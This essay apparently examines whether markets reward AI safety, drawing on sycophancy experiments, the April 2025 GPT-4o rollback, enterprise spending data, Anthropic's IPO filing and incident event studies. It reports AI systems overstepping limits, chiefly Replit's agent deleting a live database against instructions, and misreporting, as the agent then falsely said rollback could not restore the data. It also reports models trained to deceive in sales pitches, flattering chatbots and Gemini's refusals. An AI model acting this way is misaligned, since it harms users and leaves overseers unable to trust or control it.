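El and Zou's test with people also leaves it unclear whether audiences reward deception. They showed 38 participants two pitches for each of 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, which is close to the simulated result. But at a deception rate of 2.6 percent, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been deceptive, so the participants must mostly have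 preferred its pitches for other reasons. In the terms of the Price equation, training on audience feedback made the models themselves worse. To measure selection, El and Zou would have had to compare honest and deceptive pitches from the same model.

When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safety checks rejected the election task but allowed them to train it to sell products and attract engagement.

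### Do people prefer a flattering chatbot?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

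The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight rounds.

Participants rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher. They also trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9 percent more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. But after the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot considered themselves 25 percent more in the right than the other group and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent apologized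 or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after an approving one. Part of the harm from flattery therefore falls on the other person in the conflict.

The live chat compared approval only with disapproval, though, and people may simply prefer approval to a scolding. According to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse. The researchers did not include a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

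In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with each of three unlabeled chatbots: one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

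The appeal persisted in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned most participants to one of the three chatbots for 12 conversations. Users of the flattering chatbot kept rating it more helpful and understanding than the neutral group rated theirs, and they felt more understood as the weeks passed. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). Users are unlikely to blame a chatbot for that, so this kind of harm would seldom lead them to cancel a subscription.

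*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for extra flattery. Each of the 1,510 participants completed ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. After each chat, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and one of these answers took effect for 1 percent of participants.

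The extra flattery reduced the share of participants who wanted the same chatbot by 1.5 percentage points, from around 65 percent, a difference that was only marginally significant. Participants also found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 percent of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic AI would push them apart. Most of this moderating benefit disappeared with the more flattering chatbot.

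The two sets of results are compatible, because Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more flattering version. People may want more approval than a neutral adviser gives but less than a flatterer gives. The subject probably matters too, since being wrong about a budget hurts less than being wrong about a friend.

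Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, and sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. The pattern fits a market where companies have already found the level of flattery that users like. Developers in such a market would be penalized for extreme sycophancy but have no market incentive to remove the rest.

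Users in this experiment were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, nearly four times the effect of adding flattery. Hendrycks would expect this result, although the newer model may have differed in many ways besides capability.

Customers can punish only the faults they notice. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy easily told the more sycophantic ones from the less sycophantic. In ordinary use, they may not think to look for it. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the flattering AI as objective or fair. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, one participant did worse with a highly sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own poor questions. Another gave a less sycophantic chatbot a low reliability score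 because it had contradicted their mistaken theory.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally tested whether users liked flattery on a far larger scale when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company ran A/B tests with a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and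 chose to rely on the user data despite the testers' doubts.

OpenAI finished rolling out the new version of ChatGPT on Friday, April 25. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

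The user metrics and the backlash were based on different evidence. A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one answer, and an A/B test averages the reactions of users who mostly see their own conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. After the release, people could also judge the update by answers that others had received, including the worst ones. Critics, including AI experts and former executives, could object to what the chatbot might do to someone else even if their own conversations contained only flattery.

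OpenAI chose the more sycophantic model based on its metrics, and public criticism helped reverse that choice within days. The episode doesn't show how strong either pressure was, because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures for users' preference or the number of complaints, and no comparison group kept the update. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback that weekend, so some of the pressure to withdraw the update may have come from the same kind of data that had supported it.

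The rollback removed only the latest increase in sycophancy. In their experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues used flattering replies from a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update. GPT-4o was therefore already telling people in the wrong that they were right, and no comparable outcry had forced OpenAI to change it. Plaintiffs have since cited GPT-4o's design in lawsuits.

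OpenAI promised to change its safety practices as well as the model. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. That last commitment matters most for the competition to release models quickly, because a safety concern could then delay a product that users like. But OpenAI made the commitment in the week of a scandal, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do when a rival was about to release a better model.

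In its first account, OpenAI also said that users would be able to choose among several default personalities. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that this would do little to reduce sycophancy, since most participants given a choice picked the flattering option.

### What people would pay for

People can say they like a product without giving anything up, so some researchers estimate how much they would pay for a feature. In a discrete choice experiment, participants repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) argues that this method is more reliable than other ways of asking people what they prefer, because it resembles real decisions that require trade-offs.

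*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) applies the method to subscription plans for AI assistants. Plans varied at random in price, in whether people at the company could review the user's conversations, in whether it could train on the user's data, and in whether answers could include sponsored content. The analysis gives each plan a utility, U, which is a score for how attractive it is:

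U = β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsored answers + β₄ × price + ε

Each β is the effect of a feature on the plan's appeal, and ε covers everything else that affects it. Dividing a feature's β by the β for price gives the feature's value in dollars. If human review reduces a plan's appeal as much as a price increase of $11.20 a month, people would pay $11.20 a month to avoid the review.

That was the estimate for human review. Respondents valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month and keeping their data out of training at $2.97. They nonetheless gave price as the main reason for 38 percent of their choices. The dollar amounts are based on survey answers, and people might pay less with their own money.

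The experiment shows that some consumers would reward a company for being more careful, at least with privacy. The plans did not differ in how often the assistant gave false or dangerous answers, so the estimates don't show how much consumers value reliability or safety. Those may also be harder to sell than privacy, because few customers could judge a claim about the rate of harmful answers, whereas a company can state in a sentence that no employee will read a customer's chats.

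*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covers a newer product, AI agents that carry out tasks for their users. Greater trust in AI was associated with about 50 percent higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, while concern about privacy had no significant association. But among people willing to make a one-time payment, those more worried about privacy named somewhat larger sums.

Flattery increased trust in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so sycophancy could be profitable even though nobody asks for it, if trust leads people to buy subscriptions. The link between trust and buying is tentative, because the survey measured trust in AI generally, and people who already like AI may both trust it and want to buy it.

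### From participants to paying customers

El and Zou's simulated shoppers never received a product, so they could not learn from a bad purchase. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real buyer who found that it wasn't might return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented claims, and that a simulated audience may favor messages written in its own style. They also argue that simulations will become more realistic if people let AI assistants shop for them, because the buyer will then be a language model too.

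Most of the experiments with people were short. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats had a single conversation, and the chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's study averaged about three minutes. Even three weeks is short compared with the months or years over which subscribers decide whether to keep paying. Over that time, some users may tire of flattery or learn that it misled them, while others may come to depend on it. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so their results may not apply to people who mainly use chatbots to write code.

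Consumers' preferences are also a poor guide to what businesses will want. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel can enjoy the flattery and may never connect it with a lost friendship, whereas a company whose chatbot misleads a customer may have to pay compensation. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks are slightly closer to a business decision, since a wrong answer in several of them cost the participant a $3 bonus, and their participants did not want extra flattery. A bank or hospital has far more to lose from a bad answer, so it has a much stronger reason to buy an AI system that corrects its users.

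## What business customers asked for and bought

If real companies reason like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, they should ask suppliers for reliable systems and for auditability, meaning that someone can log, inspect and later explain what a system did. They should also spend more with the suppliers that provide both.

### What buyers say they want

In *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, the research and advisory firm Gartner asked 70 people for their main concern apart from cost. Performance and accuracy came first with 36 percent, about five votes ahead of integration with other software (29 percent). Data privacy and security came third with 23 percent. None of the answer options covered harm to people outside the company.

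In *The $2.3 Billion Disconnect* (2025), the AI vendor Perspective AI reported that 32 of the 43 business buyers it asked refused to accept 10 percent less accuracy in return for 20 percent faster integration. That suggests they care more about correct answers than about quick installation, but it doesn't show that they would wait three months for a developer to finish testing a better model.

Governance or expertise came first in other surveys. In MiDATA's *What Do Companies Prioritize in AI Adoption?* (2026), 200 business leaders ranked information security and governance highest, though more than half of the companies had no immediate plans to adopt AI. IBM's *How to scale AI in 2026* draws on a survey of 400 technical and business staff and calls governance, security and cost efficiency decisive. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, found that 52 percent of organizations considered a vendor's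 expertise, 45 percent its price and 39 percent the speed of implementation.

All five surveys come from companies that sell AI products or advice about them, and survey sponsors can easily find demand for what they sell. IBM, for example, sells software for governing AI. The surveys are still reasonable evidence that buyers dislike errors and data leaks, because both cost them money, but they are much weaker evidence that buyers want protection for anyone else.

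Companies have been slow to leave AI agents unattended. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) reported that he and a colleague at Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, found that business use of AI fell sharply at weekends, following the same pattern as ordinary card spending. He reasoned that if agents were working around the clock, AI use would be spread more evenly across the week than other activity. People apparently still start and supervise most of the work, perhaps because they don't trust the agents or because they have no work for them at weekends. Spending data can't distinguish between these explanations.

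### Where the money went

Purchases are better evidence than survey answers, though estimates of purchases can also come from interested parties. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 12 percent of business spending on language models in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's share fell from 50 to 27 percent, and Google's rose from 7 to 21 percent. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

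Ramp has no such stake in the result, and it counts actual payments. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that 19.5 percent of the businesses on its platform paid for Anthropic's products in January 2026, up from about 4 percent a year earlier, while 35.9 percent paid for OpenAI's. By April Anthropic was ahead, with 34.4 percent to OpenAI's 32.3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. The Decoder cautions that Ramp's customers are mostly American and that its index records whether a company pays a provider, not how much.

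Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was narrow and may depend on the measure. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives Ramp's figures for May as 41 percent for Anthropic and 39 percent for OpenAI. Both had gained almost seven points in a month, so a change in Ramp's sample or method may explain part of the rise. Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) reports that OpenAI was recovering by August. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) describes a survey of 162 companies that month, in which 33 percent mainly used OpenAI's platform to build and run agents, 24 percent used Google's and 11 percent used Anthropic's.

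Customers can put pressure on a supplier only if they can take their business elsewhere. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, 11 percent of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66 percent moved to a newer model from the same provider. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, describes the cost of switching between models as minimal. Switching can be rare even at minimal cost, because companies tend to add a second supplier and keep the first. Kharazian found that 16 percent of businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, twice the share a year before. A company with two suppliers can punish one by sending more of its work to the other, without ending a contract.

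If most customers stay with their supplier and upgrade to its next model, as 66 percent did, a developer that releases late makes them wait, and those with a second supplier can easily use that supplier's model in the meantime. Business demand may therefore reward both reliability and fast releases.

Price also affects which models customers choose. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, so its users can switch easily. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. Closed models, which customers can use but not download, processed about 80 percent of the tokens, or pieces of text. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 percent as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US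 developers handled only 23 percent of the traffic, though their total use was still growing. The two shares are not fully comparable because the later one excludes other companies' closed models.

For more expensive models, the share of tokens also understates the share of spending. If 2025 prices still held and all other models cost as little as an open one, 23 percent of the tokens would account for about 70 percent of the spending. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found almost no relation between a model's price and how much people used it. It infers that businesses will pay more for "trusted" models when the stakes are high. But usage records don't show what buyers trusted a model to do, which may have been to solve harder problems.

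By mid-2026, many companies were trying to cut their AI bills. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and a technology executive calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheap Chinese models attracted some cost-conscious businesses but did not visibly reduce the number that paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Growth in AI spending had slowed by the autumn, to 1.65 percent in October, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

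### Safety or better code?

Anthropic presents itself as devoted to AI safety and earns much of its money from businesses, so its sales are the obvious test of whether safety is good for business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, commits the company to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests.

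In the filing, Anthropic also claims that businesses buy Claude because it follows written rules about safety and honesty, according to the summary in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay $100,000 or more, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). A company selling shares faces legal penalties for false sales figures, so these numbers deserve more trust than a vendor's survey, but the company's explanation of its sales is closer to advertising.

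The timing of Anthropic's growth fits the rival explanation, that Claude was better at writing software. Anthropic has called itself a safety company since it began, but for years it sold little. Its reputation hardly changed, so it is a poor explanation for such uneven growth. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, the year it launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was $11.6 billion.

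Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, about $1.1 billion between them, according to McEachran (2026) in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Some investors guessed that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both programming tools, according to 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, a Chinese report on the filing. Both tools also offer rival developers' models, so they could easily send work to those instead. By contrast, Rijo found that business users of Claude who don't write code spent less than $75 a month on average.

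Growth then slowed when Claude's lead in quality shrank. Revenue rose 144 percent from the first to the second quarter of 2026, but only 45 percent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by an industry blogger, attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of three successive Claude Opus models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. It also mentions claims that business slows in summer. None of these explanations involves customers finding Claude less safe.

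Coding ability therefore explains the pattern of sales better than safety does, but safety may still have mattered. Buyers may treat it as an entry requirement, rejecting any supplier that fails a security review and then choosing the best performer among the rest. Safety would then matter to every sale without explaining why some of the suppliers that passed sold more than others. The two explanations also overlap, because a coding agent that follows instructions and leaves other files alone is both a better product and a safer one. Separating them would require two models with the same price and abilities but different safety records, and the sales figures contain no such pair.

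Under the Price equation, safety can also spread when customers choose a system for other reasons. If Claude is safer than its rivals, the average system in use becomes safer as Claude gains market share, even if every customer bought it for its coding ability. Biologists call this hitchhiking, when a trait spreads because it occurs alongside one that selection favors. The gain lasts only while the same developer leads in both safety and coding. If a less careful rival's system becomes better at coding, selection will favor the less safe system even if customers' views on safety haven't changed.

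### How a purchase becomes a requirement

Before signing with a supplier, a large company usually has its security staff send a questionnaire about matters such as encryption, past breaches and who can see customers' data. The answers document the supplier's practices, and they affect the model only if the supplier improves something to avoid losing the sale. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* points out that a company with four AI suppliers has to review four sets of security arrangements, which makes a standard certificate attractive.

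The main AI certification is to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It requires an organization to run a management system for AI, which means assigning responsibility, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting problems. An outside auditor checks that this management system exists and works. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give false or dangerous answers, so two certified developers can sell models that behave very differently. Still, assessing risks may lead a developer to find and fix faults.

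Data terms in contracts typically stop a supplier from training on the customer's information or limit how long the supplier can keep it. These terms protect privacy but don't change the model's answers, and they can make misuse harder to detect, because a developer that deletes conversations immediately can't search them for fraud or hacking. Mowshowitz lists the data retention terms for Fable, another Claude model, among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. If a developer keeps data to catch misuse, customers who leave because of it are penalizing a safeguard.

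An indemnity is a supplier's promise to pay if its product gets the customer sued. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to cover copyright claims against business customers over the output of its Copilot assistants, if the customers had used the built-in content filters. This kind of indemnity gives the supplier a financial reason to prevent the harm, and the condition discourages customers from switching the filters off. It constrains the assistants' behavior indirectly and only for the harm it names, so a copyright indemnity does nothing for a patient who gets false medical advice.

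Customers apply the strongest controls when they set up the system. Permission limits determine which files an agent can read, which commands it can run and which actions need a person's approval. These limits constrain the system directly without changing the model. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however badly it misinterprets an instruction. Audit logs don't prevent failures on their own, but they let a customer find out what happened and prove it to the supplier, which makes Cowen's idea of discipline by contract more practical.

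### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent builds applications from written instructions. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't restore the data, but it did when he tried it.

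Lemkin described all this on X and asked how anyone could use the product for real work if it ignored orders. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied within days that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent experimenting with new code would not touch live data. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything, and offered Lemkin a refund.

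The link from complaint to change is unusually clear because Masad named the incident when he announced the new safeguards. Replit may already have been planning some of them, since software engineers routinely keep test data apart from live data. But the case also reflects less well on the market, because Replit began selling an agent with access to live databases before adding this routine protection. It added the protection after a customer with a large audience embarrassed the company, and an unknown customer might have received only the refund.

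Replit was also a deployer of other companies' models. The new database separation reduced the harm that a faulty command could do on Replit's service. It did not make the underlying models less likely to issue one, so another deployer using the same models would have needed its own protection. Tsoy's model predicts that deployers will make this kind of repair.

### Buyers who want fewer limits

In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By February 2026 it was insisting that Anthropic remove restrictions on its models and allow any lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on February 26. He objected to mass surveillance of people in the United States, which he called incompatible with democratic values, and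 to fully autonomous weapons, for which he said current AI was not reliable enough.

Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, denied that it wanted to do either. He noted that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and argued that no company should dictate the military's operational decisions. The dispute was therefore partly about who decides how the product is used, since a contractual ban gives the supplier a say, while a promise to obey the law leaves the government to interpret it.

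President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

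OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. Hendrycks had predicted this kind of outcome, in which one developer keeps a restriction and a rival takes the business. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted that the wording would enforce these limits, because it still allowed all lawful purposes, and within days OpenAI agreed to add more explicit language on surveillance. OpenAI therefore felt some pressure to offer limits similar to Anthropic's, at least in the wording of its agreement.

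Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all resell Claude, said they would keep offering it for work unrelated to defense, and Microsoft supported Anthropic's case in court. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 19.5 percent in January, before the dispute, to 34.4 percent in April, after it. Better models could account for all of that growth, and the overall increase may hide some customers who left. Anthropic still warns investors, according to Nolan, that the conflict could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

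Anthropic could also afford to refuse, because the 2025 contract was worth at most about 1 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, although it also lost other federal work because of the order. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would have had much more to lose by keeping the same two restrictions.

Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers violating its policies or terms of service, Fried reports. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least eight times the maximum value of the defense contract. Some outside experts believe much of it came from distillation, which involves querying a model an enormous number of times to train another one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation because it helps competitors, but less financial reason to pursue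 paying customers whose violations harm only third parties.

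## Whether incidents cost developers money

An AI failure can cost its developer money even if no customer leaves. Investors may sell the company's shares because they expect lawsuits or slower growth, and insurers may raise their prices or refuse cover. Share prices react within hours, whereas a lawsuit can take years. But share prices move every day for many reasons, so a fall after an incident doesn't show how much the incident cost.

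### Separating an incident from an ordinary bad day

Economists try to isolate the effect with an event study. From past daily returns, they estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then calculate the abnormal return on the day of the event:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's actual return that day and M is the market's. α is what the share usually earns when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it moves with the market. The total effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days.

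The best-known case is Google's chatbot Bard, announced on February 6, 2023, as the company's answer to ChatGPT. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. When news of the error spread two days later, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7 percent, while the S&P 500 index fell 1.1 percent. If α was 0 and β was 1.1, the market's decline accounts for 1.2 points of the fall, and the abnormal return was −6.5 percent, or about $84 billion of the roughly $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value that day.

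An event study cannot show why investors sold. Microsoft had presented its AI search engine the day before, and Google's AI presentation in Paris that morning had disappointed many viewers. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which catalogs AI incidents and the responses to them, notes that a loss of more than $100 billion at Alphabet coincided with criticism of its technical readiness. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing retailer's earnings report, but its shares did not fall by a similar amount when these came to light a week later. Investors therefore probably sold mainly because Alphabet seemed to be lagging behind. A loss of that kind pushes developers to move faster, because the obvious remedy is to release a better chatbot soon. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later, and by April the shares had regained their earlier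 price.

The choice of benchmark can also distort the result. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel that lifts the shares of its rival AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises too, so comparing Intel with that index exaggerates Intel's loss. Comparing Alphabet with its AI rivals would exaggerate Alphabet's loss in the same way if its mistake made them more valuable.

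Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, a sample large enough to reduce the influence of any one day's news. They found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures reduced value more than older ones. Failures of accuracy hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. That order makes commercial sense, since inaccuracy makes a service worth less to customers, while unfairness may harm people who were never customers. The difference by size suggests that the effect is weakest at companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, the listed companies closest to the frontier of AI.

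*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21.04 percent in the short term. The wider financial industry lost 0.13 percent over three days. But the 21 percent is an average over only five US companies, so a single company whose shares fell 80 percent would contribute 16 points to it. It also far exceeds the loss of about 1 percent that researchers have found after cyberattacks. The five companies had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without AI incidents, so some may have been in trouble already.

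Some costs build up too gradually for an event study to detect. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) used confidential supervisory data on large US banking groups and measured each group's AI investment by its staff with AI skills. Groups that invested more had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from outside fraud, problems with clients and system failures. These costs to deployers give banks a reason to demand more reliable systems, as Tsoy's model supposes, but the developer loses money only if a bank pays less or buys elsewhere.

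### Gemini's pause and Grok's two scandals

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini model produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers and often refused requests to depict white people. On February 22, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Alphabet's shares fell about 4.5 percent the following Monday, reducing the company's market value by roughly $90 billion. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told staff that the results were unacceptable and promised better testing and a stricter launch process.

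Google had hoped to restore the feature within weeks but did not do so until late August, and at first only for paying subscribers. This is one of the clearer cases of embarrassment making a frontier developer withhold something customers wanted. The share price does not explain the length of the pause well, because it had recovered by mid-March, helped by reports that Apple might license Gemini. The pause covered only that feature, and Google continued to release new models. In May it added AI-written answers to its search results, some of which soon became notorious for advice such as putting glue on pizza.

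xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no listed shares to lose value when its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025. The company blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. It deleted Grok's posts, removed the instructions responsible and apologized. But it released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the scandal broke, and within a week it had one of the Defense Department's contracts worth up to $200 million. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, reportedly dropped xAI from a planned deal that summer. It signed one in September, at 42 cents per agency, so the scandal seems to have delayed those sales by a month or two.

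The harm was much greater a few months later. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On January 9 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later it said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California were investigating. The scandal helped lead to an EU ban on such tools. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after xAI's announcement, it still complied with most of their first requests, even when they told it that the person in the photograph had not consented.

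xAI's funding did not fall. On January 6, with the scandal already in the news, it announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. Investors had probably agreed to much of this earlier. SpaceX bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price says little about what an independent buyer would have paid. Use did not visibly fall either. Apptopia, an app analytics firm, estimated that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from about 14 percent in December to nearly 18 percent in January. Promotion on X may account for the increase, and some people may have left in disgust, but too few to reverse the growth.

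Across these episodes, developers' measured losses bore little relation to the harm done. The error about a telescope injured nobody but preceded the largest fall in market value. The sexualized images had the most victims, yet xAI's funding and use continued to grow, and the company tightened its restrictions as governments intervened.

The comparison is incomplete because xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held for most of the period. Their shares had no daily market price, so researchers cannot run an ordinary event study on them. A private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money, months apart, and by then growth can hide the effect of an incident. Investors may also never hear of a problem. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US law imposes no broad duty on developers to disclose dangerous model behavior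 that has not yet caused concrete harm.

### Which AI risks investors price

Investors might react to AI risk over years, without waiting for an incident. Economists say the market prices a risk when investors want a higher return for holding shares exposed to it, which makes raising money more expensive for the exposed companies. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether the market prices AI risk, using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained terms for both AI and risk. Such articles rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's coverage in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025.

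Shen used a statistical model to sort the articles into recurring topics, then matched the relevant topics to a standard list of seven areas of AI risk. She used the matched topics to build daily news indexes for four of those areas: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm. She then estimated how each company's shares moved when an index rose unexpectedly, and checked whether the more exposed shares earned higher returns.

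Only the misinformation index gave a reliable result. An investor who bought the shares most exposed to it and sold the least exposed would have earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month, or about 6 to 7 percent a year, after adjusting for other known risks. The result held in all 30 versions of the main statistical test, which varied the period used to measure exposure and the other factors controlled for.

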